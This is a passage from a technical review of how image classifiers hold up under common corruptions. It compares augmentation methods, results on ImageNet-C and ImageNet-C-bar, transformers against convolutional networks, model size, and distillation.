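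PRIME's mCE on ImageNet is 57.5. PRIME and AugMix are so similar in structure that comparing them shows the effect of the transformations. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, PRIME had higher accuracy than AugMix under corruption (71.6% vs. 60.7%) but lower clean accuracy (85.9% vs. 88.7%).

### Gains and training costs

All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s on the full ImageNet. The results for the two noise methods come from Rusak and colleagues, those for PRIME from Modas and colleagues, and the others from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues. Modas and colleagues measured the time increases on the 100-category subset.

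| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.1 | 76.7 | None |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 74.6 | 69.3 | Style transfer on training images |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.3 | 20% more time, and more for the consistency penalty |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 64 | 30 to 90 epochs of fine-tuning |
| ANT | 76.0 | 62 | 80 epochs of fine-tuning, plus training the noise generators |
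| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60.4 | Two image networks process the whole dataset, which triples in size |
| PRIME | 77.0 | 57.5 | 27% more time |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.6 | As for both methods |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5 | 51.3 | As for both methods |

The 20% for AugMix probably covers only the image processing, since the consistency penalty makes the network process three images instead of one. Modas and colleagues left the penalty out of PRIME on full ImageNet to save computation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix for 180 epochs, while Modas and colleagues trained PRIME for 100, so small differences between rows mean little.

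### Which corruptions improve

The next table shows how many points each method lowers the average CE by in each family, calculated from the published CE for each corruption. The last column is the share of the total improvement that comes from the three noise corruptions. This share would be 20% if a method improved every corruption equally.

| Method | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Share from noise |
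|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANT | 43 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 59% |
| Gaussian noise | 35 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 58% |
| DeepAugment | 33 | 12 | 11 | 15 | 40% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 15 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 39% |
| AugMix | 15 | 14 | 5 | 13 | 25% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 37 | 24 | 14 | 22 | 32% |

More than half of the improvement from the two noise methods is on the noise corruptions, as expected, because they train on noise. ANT is more accurate than AugMix over all 15 corruptions (51.1% against 48.3%), but AugMix is more accurate on the other 12 (50.4% against 47.7%) when the three noise corruptions are left out. Noise training still helps on those 12, where the standard network scores 42.3%. The exception is fog, where Gaussian noise training slightly reduced accuracy, as the frequency explanation predicts.

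Rusak and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap with the test by letting the generator produce noise in which neighbouring pixels are correlated. They argue that this noise differs enough from ImageNet-C's for the test to be fair. That seems doubtful, because the average CE on the noise family is still 39, the same as with ordinary ANT. The change helped a little on snow, where the CE fell from 74 to 71.

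AugMix's gains are the most even, though they are small on weather. DeepAugment's are in between. DeepAugment adds no explicit noise but improves results on the noise corruptions by 33 points, perhaps because the damaged network it passes images through leaves fine, irregular texture in its output.

### Why methods combine well

DeepAugment does much better than AugMix on noise but worse on zoom blur (a CE of 76 against 64) and motion blur (65 against 59). A network that matched the better of the two on every corruption would have an mCE of about 58.6. Combining the two methods gives an mCE of 53.6 and beats both on every corruption except brightness, so their complementary strengths explain only part of the gain. The rest may come from greater variety, because applying both methods produces distortions that neither produces alone.

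The gains from different augmentation methods partly overlap. AugMix lowers the mCE by 11.4 points and DeepAugment by 16.3, but together they lower it by 23.1 instead of 27.7. The overlap is larger for PRIME and DeepAugment. PRIME alone lowers the mCE by 19.2 points, and adding DeepAugment only brings this to 25.4.

More mixing can also increase error. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggest that the blended images may have started to resemble other categories.

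### The cost in clean accuracy

Several of these methods raise clean accuracy on ImageNet, AugMix by 1.4 points. Stylized-ImageNet lowers it by 1.5 points, and the strongest combinations lower it slightly. The loss also depends on the network and the data. DeepAugment and PRIME together lower clean accuracy by 0.6 points on the full ImageNet, but by 3.1 points with a smaller ResNet-18 on the 100-category subset. With the larger ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix together raised it from 79.3% to 79.9%. One plausible reason for the difference between networks is that a small network has less capacity to learn both clean and heavily altered images.

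Keeping clean images in every batch also limits the loss of clean accuracy. Training with Gaussian noise lowered it by only 0.2 points in Rusak and colleagues' experiments, compared with 1.9 points in Yin and colleagues'.

Whether a loss in clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often corrupted images occur. In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, Stylized-ImageNet loses 1.5 points on clean images and gains 6.0 on corrupted ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than a fifth of the images are corrupted. The threshold for DeepAugment with PRIME is under 3%. Both thresholds assume that the corruptions encountered in use are as harsh and varied as ImageNet-C's.

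### Larger networks, transformers and pretrained models

Hendrycks and colleagues also lowered the mCE of the larger ResNeXt-101 from 66.7 to 44.5 with DeepAugment and AugMix, almost as large a gain as on the ResNet-50. The same network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, without these augmentations, had an mCE of 51.7. The pretrained version had higher clean accuracy (82.2% against 79.9%) and did better on fog and brightness.

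That experiment compares augmentation with pretraining but doesn't combine them. Web-scale data already includes degraded pictures, so augmentation may add less to models trained on it. A gain measured on a ResNet-50 is a poor guide to the gain for those models or for vision transformers. Qin and colleagues got only a small gain on vision transformers from their patch-based augmentation, but that method doesn't add as wide a variety of distortions as AugMix or PRIME.

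## Do the gains hold on corruptions outside the benchmark?

Even when training excludes the test corruptions, as in AugMix, an augmentation can produce images that look like them. Part of the gain on ImageNet-C may then come from this resemblance, and that part should shrink on corruptions that look different from the training images.

Mintun and colleagues first ran a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each with one kind of augmentation, such as shifting or recolouring, and overlaid several altered copies of each image as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. Networks trained with geometric changes clearly beat one trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes showed no gain. The geometric changes probably helped because overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph produces something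 like a blur.

### Measuring how close an augmentation comes to a corruption

To test the idea more widely, they needed a number for resemblance. They describe any image transform $t$, whether augmentation or corruption, by its average effect on a network's internal features. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the activations in the last hidden layer of a network trained with ordinary augmentation only. Then

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right],$$

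averaged over a fixed sample of training images. Two transforms are similar if their values of $f$ are close, even if their programs have nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme $p_a$ produces many different transforms. One could compare the scheme's average with the average of the corruption $p_c$, but Mintun and colleagues use the single closest transform in a large random sample $\mathbb{A}$ from the scheme. They call this the minimal sample distance (MSD):

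$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}\sim p_a}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\rVert.$$

In an invented example with two features, noise lies at (4, 0) and blur at (0, 4). A scheme that applies noise to one image in 20 and blur to the rest has its average at (0.2, 3.8), which is 5.4 from noise. Its MSD to noise is still zero, because some of its samples lie exactly at the noise point.

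A network trained with this scheme would probably handle noise well. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. As that share fell, the MSD stayed low too, but the distance between averages grew steadily. The researchers suggest that networks can memorise rare training examples.

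In the main experiment they used nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and treated each of the $2^9=512$ subsets as an augmentation scheme. They trained a network with each scheme and compared its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the scheme's MSD to that corruption. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings match exactly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was much lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). They suspect that their features represent brightness poorly because it varies so much between ordinary photographs.

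These correlations could instead reflect variety, since a scheme with more operations is more varied, which may itself help, and is also more likely to come near any given corruption. A second experiment largely answers this objection. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transforms from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on fixed subsets. About 1,000 random transforms matched full AugMix. About 100 of the closest beat it by roughly one percentage point, while the most distant lowered accuracy by about five points. All of these transforms came from the same operations, so the differences in accuracy came from how closely they resembled the test corruptions.

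### A second benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions

ImageNet-C-bar (C-bar for short) tests what happens when the resemblance is missing. Mintun and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and noise, each at ten strengths that left the picture recognisable to people.
2. They drew 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten of these corruptions at five strengths. A baseline network's average error on each candidate had to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
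3. They measured how far each candidate lies from ImageNet-C. For every new corruption they took the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, and then averaged these distances.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to the distance, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the top ten.

Step 2 matters because stronger distortions tend to be further from all other corruptions, so without it the procedure would probably have picked the harshest ones. The final ten include checkerboards, concentric sine waves, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before they looked at results for any special augmentation, so they didn't choose corruptions to make those methods look bad.

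The table gives the average error of ResNet-50s in per cent, not normalized by AlexNet's error. AutoAugment is a set of augmentations that an algorithm tuned for accuracy on clean images, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of each image. The gains are percentage-point reductions in error compared with ordinary training. The last column is calculated from the published errors and leaves out "blue noise sample", one of the ten corruptions.

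| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on C-bar | Gain on C-bar without blue noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
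| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 |

Every special augmentation has a higher error on C-bar than on ImageNet-C, although the ordinary network has about the same error on both. The size of the rise is a poor guide to how well a method generalises. Error rises by 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment with AugMix, but Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its gain on ImageNet-C, while the combination keeps more than half. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are level on ImageNet-C but more than four points apart on C-bar.

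Blue noise sample resembles impulse noise, except that it seems to scatter dark pixels where impulse noise has bright ones. Mintun and colleagues say their distance measure may have failed by including it. Without it, the gains of AutoAugment, Stylized-ImageNet, Patch Gaussian and ANT shrink almost to zero and are not much larger than the variation between training runs. AugMix and DeepAugment still help, though unevenly. Together they cut error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about two on inverse sparkles.

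The losses on C-bar are specific to augmentation, or nearly so. Mintun and colleagues tested five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. Error rose by 1.1 points for a large network pretrained on web photographs and by 0.1 for one trained with Noisy Student, which does include some augmentation. Error fell by 2.3 to 3.4 points for the other three, one of them a small vision transformer.

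The gains from augmentation therefore seem to be partly specific to ImageNet-C and partly general, and the general share depends mostly on how varied the augmentation is. AugMix and DeepAugment produce many kinds of distortion, some of which are likely to resemble a new corruption, while the noise methods produce only one kind. Variety explains the results for Stylized-ImageNet less well, since its painted images look nothing like those in either benchmark. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it helps mainly with corruptions that affect fine detail, which are less common in C-bar than in ImageNet-C.

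Mintun and colleagues chose several of the C-bar corruptions, such as checkerboards and sine waves, because they were unfamiliar, not because they were common. Cameras don't add these to photographs, so higher error on them need not matter in practice. But the CIFAR-10 version also includes transverse chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens leaves along edges. Compared with ordinary training, Patch Gaussian lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0% to 17.0% but raised the error on chromatic aberration from 42.9% to 59.5%.

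### Splitting the corruptions themselves

Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to a training set and the benchmark's corruptions to a test set. Both sets are tiny, with about ten basic operations in the first and 15 corruptions in the second. Standard machine learning practice would also call for a validation set, made of corruptions unlike those in the test set. Researchers could tune a method on the validation corruptions and use the test corruptions only once, at the end. ImageNet-C's own four validation corruptions are too similar to the test set for this purpose.

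This is a different problem from repeatedly reusing the same photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs by ImageNet's original procedure and found that accuracy fell by 11% to 14%. Accuracy on the new images was close to a linear function of accuracy on the old ones, so the better models mostly stayed ahead, whereas the order of the methods changes on C-bar.

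A fixed list of corruptions also has advantages. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, presented the fixed set as a way to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". If every group chose its own held-out corruptions, the field would again lack a common benchmark, as it did before ImageNet-C. But Gavrikov and Keuper note that a model can in theory overfit any fixed dataset, and C-bar is itself a fixed list of ten corruptions. Publishing a new set from time to time would be a reasonable compromise, though it would make old results harder to compare with new ones.

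### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested many augmentations on both kinds of benchmark. Their method trains on a mixture of real and generated images, redraws some of them in the style of paintings, and adds TrivialAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations. The table gives accuracy in per cent on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another.

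| Training | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 53.0 | 58.1 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| AugMix | 63.0 | 58.3 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.0 | 58.6 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| Siedel and colleagues' method | 71.1 | 61.6 | 49.3 | 44.7 |

AugMix leads Mixup and CutMix by ten points on CIFAR-100-C but by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100-C-bar. On TinyImageNet, Mixup and CutMix lead AugMix. A researcher who saw only the standard benchmark would wrongly conclude that Mixup and CutMix do little for robustness to these other corruptions.

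The new method keeps 65% of its gain on CIFAR-100 and 56% on TinyImageNet, and it has the best result in every column of the table. But its lead isn't always secure. TrivialAugment combined with a form of Mixup that adds noise to the network's features scored 2.9 points below the new method on CIFAR-100-C and 0.8 above it on CIFAR-100-C-bar. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each method, so a difference of less than a point means little.

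On the full ImageNet, Yang and colleagues also found that Mixup helped more on unfamiliar corruptions. It lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 5.0 points on ImageNet-C and 8.0 on C-bar, while TrivialAugment lowered it by 6.4 and 3.9. Unlike in the 2021 results, AugMix's gain held on C-bar (4.6 points, against 3.9 on ImageNet-C), but its ImageNet-C gain in this shorter training run was only about a third of the 11.4 points found earlier.

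They also tested their own method, which keeps a network's most stable early filters, on ImageNetV2-C, and this allows a finer comparison. ImageNetV2-C applies the 15 standard corruptions to the new photographs from Recht and colleagues. The table averages the change in mCE over the 11 combinations of network and training in their main comparison. Six of the 11 are ResNet-50s, so the combinations are not independent.

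| Benchmark | What differs from ImageNet-C | Average reduction in mCE (points) | Combinations that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Nothing | 3.7 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2-C | The photographs | 3.0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | The corruptions, which follow scene geometry | 1.7 | 0 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | The corruptions, chosen to look unlike the originals | 1.1 | 4 |

Most of the gain remains when the photographs change, but less than a third remains when the corruptions are unfamiliar. This supports the 2021 claim that the benchmark's weak point is its list of corruptions. Some networks did keep their gains on unfamiliar corruptions. For ConvNeXt-base, a large modern convolutional network, the method lowered the mCE by 2.9 points on ImageNet-C and 3.0 on C-bar.

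Part of the difference may come from how Yang and colleagues designed the method, which finds stable filters by comparing clean images with degraded copies. They tried seven ways of degrading the copies and compared the resulting ResNet-18s by accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2-C. Both datasets use the 15 test corruptions, so these in effect also served as validation corruptions. The option they chose combines contrast changes with noise, which closely resembles four of the 15. This choice probably had little effect, since all seven options beat ordinary training and the best two tied at 34.9%.

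*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) introduced the corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC and tested them mainly on networks that estimate depth and surface orientation. Varied two-dimensional augmentation lowered those networks' error only slightly, so transfer is also limited on tasks other than object classification.

### How often do new methods report held-out corruptions?

No one seems to have counted systematically, but recent papers still commonly define robustness as performance on the standard corruptions. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) describes its robustness test as mCE on ImageNet-C. *MoireDB* (2025), which replaces PixMix's fractals with interference patterns, uses the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-C, and *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) averages accuracy over all 19.

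Some tests labelled as held out are also weaker than they sound. *BIRD* (2025), a method for passing robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the 15 standard corruptions and tests the second on the four validation corruptions, some of which closely resemble corruptions among the 15.

Leaderboards reinforce the habit of testing on the original benchmark. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, scores corruption robustness on the 15 original corruptions. Siedel and colleagues report that its top method for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with noise and Mixup. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, NoisyMix beats their basic method by a point on the standard corruptions, but they give no C-bar result for it.

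Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a wider version of the problem, in which a system improves on a metric that stands for some goal, such as robustness, while getting worse at its main task or on other metrics. They examined 74 influential papers across several fields of AI, published between 2018 and mid-2023. Of these, 62 tried to improve such a metric and 48 checked the effect on other metrics, but 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the metric. Most of the C-bar results are milder than specification overfitting, since the methods usually gain less there but don't get worse. Patch Gaussian's result on chromatic aberration does fit the definition.

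Roth and colleagues are concerned partly because of regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and leaves much of how to measure this to technical standards. A standard based on a fixed, published list of corruptions would give developers a legal reason to optimise for that list.

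## Are transformers and larger networks more robust?

Most of the augmentation experiments above use a ResNet-50 and change only its training images. The other option is to change the network. Vision transformers looked more robust soon after they appeared, but between 2021 and 2023 several research groups disagreed about whether their advantage came from the architecture or from their training.

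### Early comparisons

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) measured the ImageNet-C accuracy of ResNets and ViTs, the original vision transformers. The networks had between 23 million and 965 million parameters. Some trained only on ImageNet, and others trained first on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images) or JFT-300M (300 million).

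When trained only on ImageNet, the ViTs were less accurate on corrupted images than ResNets of similar size, and larger ViTs did no better than smaller ones. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, most of the ViTs were more robust, and after pretraining on JFT-300M, they led on most corruptions. *Vision Transformers Are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2022) also found transformers more robust. A popular explanation was that attention can combine information from distant parts of the image.

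In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that such comparisons between transformers and CNNs were unfair. The comparisons often set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a transformer with 86 million, and the two models were trained on different data, for different numbers of epochs and with different augmentation.

### Matching size and training

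Bai and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT of about 22 million parameters whose training recipe works without extra data. After 100 epochs of training, the two models had almost identical accuracy on clean images. The ResNet was less accurate on corrupted images, and they tried to close that gap by changing how they trained it.

They call their ImageNet-C score mCE, but the scores are almost certainly plain average errors, and the table treats them that way. Their ResNet-50 scores 57.9, close to the 58.1% average error that Mintun and colleagues measured and far from the usual mCE of 76.7. Each pair of numbers gives the ResNet first and DeiT-S second.

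| ResNet | Matched with DeiT-S on | Clean accuracy (%) | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | Size, epochs | 76.9 / 76.8 | 57.9 / 48.0 | 9.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | Size, epochs, recipe | 76.3 / 76.8 | 55.6 / 48.0 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | Size, epochs | 75.7 / 76.8 | 52.3 / 48.0 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-101, 300 epochs | Recipe, clean accuracy | 80.2 / 79.9 | 45.8 / 42.8 | 3.0 |

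Changing the training recipe alone narrowed the gap at 100 epochs from 9.9 points to 4.3. This only partly supports Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the key to the gap is the transformer's attention-based design and not the recipe. The second row also shows that using the same recipe for both models isn't always fair. DeiT's optimiser, AdamW, raised the ResNet-50's error from 56.9% to 59.3%, and the ResNet did best with its own optimiser plus two of DeiT's three augmentations.

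A smaller difference between transformers and ResNets remained. DeiT-S had 3 points less error than a ResNet-101 with the same clean accuracy and twice as many parameters. The larger DeiT-B had 38.0% error, against 40.8% for a ResNet-200. Neither clean accuracy nor the training recipe explains this gap, so something in the architecture probably does.

### Rebuilding the convolutional network

Two of the same researchers then argued the opposite in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). The study trained every network with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and kept the computation per image roughly equal. It started from four ResNet variants with depthwise convolutions, in which each filter processes a single input channel. All four matched DeiT-S on clean accuracy (79.6% to 80.0%, against 79.8%), but their error on ImageNet-C was 5 to 7 points higher.

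They borrowed three features from transformers:

- **Patches at the input.** A ResNet begins with overlapping filters and then pools their responses, while a ViT begins with separate patches.
- **Larger filters.** Filters up to 13 positions wide replaced the usual 3, in partial imitation of attention's wide view.
- **Fewer activation and normalisation layers.** A ResNet block has three activation layers, which apply the nonlinear function, and three normalisation layers. The modified blocks have one of each.

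The table gives the average change over the four networks, calculated from their published results. A negative number in the last column means fewer mistakes.

| Change | Clean accuracy (points) | Error on ImageNet-C (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches 4 pixels wide | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Patches 8 pixels wide | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| Patches 16 pixels wide | −1.7 | −5.1 |
| A stack of small convolutions at the input | −0.3 | −0.7 |
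| One activation and one normalisation layer per block | +0.5 | −1.8 |
| 16-pixel patches and larger filters | −1.2 | −5.9 |
| All three features | −0.4 | −7.0 |

The patches account for most of the gain. They also lower clean accuracy, so a network can become more robust without recognising clean photographs better. Removing layers takes more care because the effect depends on which ones remain. In one of the four networks, keeping only the first of its three activation layers lowered clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%, but keeping only the second raised it to 80.1%.

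With all three features, the four convolutional networks had errors between 40.9% and 42.3%, compared with 42.8% for DeiT-S. Wang and colleagues tuned details such as the positions of the remaining layers using robustness tests that included ImageNet-C, while DeiT-S had no such tuning. The lead of 0.5 to 1.9 points is therefore better read as a tie, but even a tie shows that a network doesn't need attention to match a transformer's robustness.

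Larger patches seem to help up to a point and then hurt. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who tested patch widths of 16 and 32 pixels for most models, found that ViTs pretrained on enough data did better with smaller patches. Smaller patches also require much more computation in a ViT, whereas Wang and colleagues held computation fixed by adding or removing blocks. Sixteen pixels may be near the best width for photographs of the usual size. ViTs with 32-pixel patches also lost much more accuracy than those with 16-pixel patches when Bhojanapalli and colleagues searched for harmful shifts and rotations.

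### Comparing each family at its best

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, thought it was a mistake to train CNNs and transformers with the same recipe, because that handicaps whichever family the recipe doesn't suit. They compared published networks that had all been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, each with its own recipe. They also didn't match the networks by size. They considered parameter count a poor measure of size, since two ViTs with about 305 million parameters each can differ in patch size, so that one needs 15 billion operations per image and the other 61 billion.

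Pinto and colleagues tested models on unusually difficult photographs (ImageNet-A), renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches and the new photographs collected by Recht and colleagues. They didn't use ImageNet-C, so their results bear more on the dispute over architecture than on corruption. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that adopts many transformer design choices, was level with or ahead of Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows. At about 88 million parameters, ConvNeXt scored 62.5% on the renditions and Swin 59.6%. At about 195 million, ConvNeXt scored 64.6% and Swin 64.2%, and Swin was slightly ahead on the difficult photographs. Pinto and colleagues found "no clear winner".

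They also tested whether attention leads a network to learn sounder features. They joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that either half was enough to give the label, and fine-tuned each network on the pairs. Then they randomly replaced one half. Replacing the photographs barely affected accuracy for nearly all the networks, while replacing the digits lowered it to about 50%, which is chance. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned to use the digits, which were easier, and ignore the photographs.

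Input resolution had a large effect on these tests. Fine-tuning on images 384 pixels wide instead of 224 raised ConvNeXt-B from 52.6% to 63.3% on the difficult photographs and from 62.5% to 64.1% on the renditions. ViT-B also gained on the difficult photographs, but fell from 43.1% to 40.6% on the renditions. Preprocessing also affects accuracy. Using the resizing and cropping that a software library recommends raised one large ResNet's clean accuracy from 78.2% to 84.5% without changing its weights. These results are a good reason to check the input settings before crediting an architecture, though they may not carry over to noise or fog.

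### How much does clean accuracy explain?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues benchmarked 55 networks, some trained by their developers and others by Liu's group. The table shows some of the networks trained only on ImageNet, with mCE normalized by AlexNet's errors as usual. Differences between rows reflect both architecture and training recipe.

| Network | Family | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
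|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 24 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 57 | 78.2 | 69.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 48 | 83.2 | 49.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 189 | 84.3 | 44.6 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 21 | 74.4 | 68.0 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 83 | 75.8 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L | Transformer | 290 | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 47 | 83.2 | 54.9 |
| XCiT-S | Transformer | 45 | 82.4 | 49.9 |
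| XCiT-L | Transformer | 180 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Robustness closely follows clean accuracy. Across the benchmark's 24 networks with ordinary ImageNet training, a linear fit on clean accuracy explains about 91% of the variation in mCE, and each extra point of clean accuracy goes with an mCE about 3 points lower. This doesn't prove that higher clean accuracy causes robustness, because newer networks also train with stronger augmentation, which can improve both.

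The networks that depart from the line don't divide neatly into transformers and convolutional networks. The three ViTs have an mCE 7 to 10 points lower than their clean accuracy predicts. ViT-B matches ResNet-50 on clean images, but its mCE is 11 points lower. The two Swin networks are about 6 points worse than predicted, the three ResNets are 3 to 5 points worse, and the three ConvNeXts are within 1.5 points of the line. Swin uses 4-pixel patches and a standard ViT uses 16-pixel patches, which fits the patch result of Wang and colleagues, but the two architectures differ in many other ways.

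Liu and colleagues credit the robustness of modern networks more to patches, large filters and fewer normalisation layers than to attention. They may be right, but the evidence for this comes from the 2022 experiments, because comparing finished networks can't separate the effects of their components. Liu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against severity, and the networks ranked in much the same order from mild to severe corruption. So the choice between these networks, at least, doesn't depend on how severe the corruption is.

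Results depend heavily on which published weights are tested, even within one architecture. Pinto and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. One had 78.0% clean accuracy and scored 43.2% on the renditions, and the other had 84.6% and scored 56.8%. That difference is larger than most of the differences between families that these papers discuss.

### Does size help?

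The 2019 results suggested that larger networks are more robust, since ResNeXt-101 had a lower mCE (62.2 against 68.2) and relative mCE than the smaller ResNeXt-50. But parameter count is a poor predictor of robustness across designs. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, DenseNet-121 has 8 million parameters and an mCE of 73.4, while VGG-16 has 131 million and an mCE of 90.3.

For a given architecture, how much a larger network improves robustness depends on the training data. When both are trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L has an mCE only 3.4 points lower than ViT-S, despite having 14 times as many parameters. XCiT, another transformer, does not improve with four times the parameters. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the mCE is 52.9 for ViT-S and 34.7 for ViT-L. Larger ConvNeXt models lower the mCE by about 5 points without pretraining and 7 with it.

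Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the same dependence at a larger scale. With JFT-300M pretraining, error on ImageNet-C fell steadily as networks grew, and it fell faster for ViTs than for ResNets. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, it did not fall faster for ViTs.

Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that rebuilt the ResNets) reached a less favorable conclusion in their survey of corruption robustness. They re-tested networks from early convolutional ones to recent foundation models and concluded that robustness doesn't necessarily grow with model or data size, and that the gains from large models are negligible for the computation they need. The disagreement is partly about how much extra computation is acceptable. Using four times the parameters to lower mCE by 7 points may be worthwhile on a server but not on a drone.

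More recent evidence on general-purpose models is also mixed. In the 2026 study of embedding stability described earlier, larger versions of DINOv2 were more stable, but this was mostly not true of CLIP. The study used mild image changes, so it doesn't show which model is more accurate under heavy corruption.

### Smaller networks for deployment

Phones and cameras often can't run the largest networks, so developers shrink them by pruning, which removes some of the weights, or by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. A third method, distillation, trains a student network to reproduce the predicted probabilities of a teacher network.

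Bai and colleagues used distillation to test whether robustness can pass from a transformer to a ResNet, and Wang and colleagues repeated the test with their modified networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with a teacher, with corrupted accuracy averaged over ImageNet-C.

| Student | Teacher | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | 76.3 → 76.7 | 44.4 → 45.8 |
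| DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | 76.8 → 76.2 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| ResNet with depthwise convolutions | DeiT-S | 79.7 → 79.5 | 49.9 → 49.2 |
| The same with all three borrowed features | DeiT-S | 79.4 → 79.3 | 57.7 → 58.8 |

Distillation had little effect on corrupted accuracy in the eight networks that Wang and colleagues tried, ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.1. Each student mostly kept the robustness of its own design, possibly because it was trained to match its teacher's outputs on the training images, which include few heavily corrupted ones. The students were also about as large as their teachers. Developers who need a small model normally distil it from a much larger one, and the benefit could be greater in that case.

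Choosing a better small design may improve robustness more than using a larger network. DeiT-Mini, with about 10 million parameters, was more robust than a ResNet-18 with 12 million and roughly matched a ResNet-50 with 25 million.

Neither group tested pruning or quantisation. A ResNet with 936 million parameters often does only marginally better than a version with 232 million, and Pinto and colleagues ask how many weights the larger one could lose before that advantage disappears. The distilled ResNet-50 came within 0.1 points of its teacher on clean photographs but was 6.2 points behind on corrupted ones, so compressed networks need to be tested on corrupted images too.

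## What does pretraining on web-scale data add?

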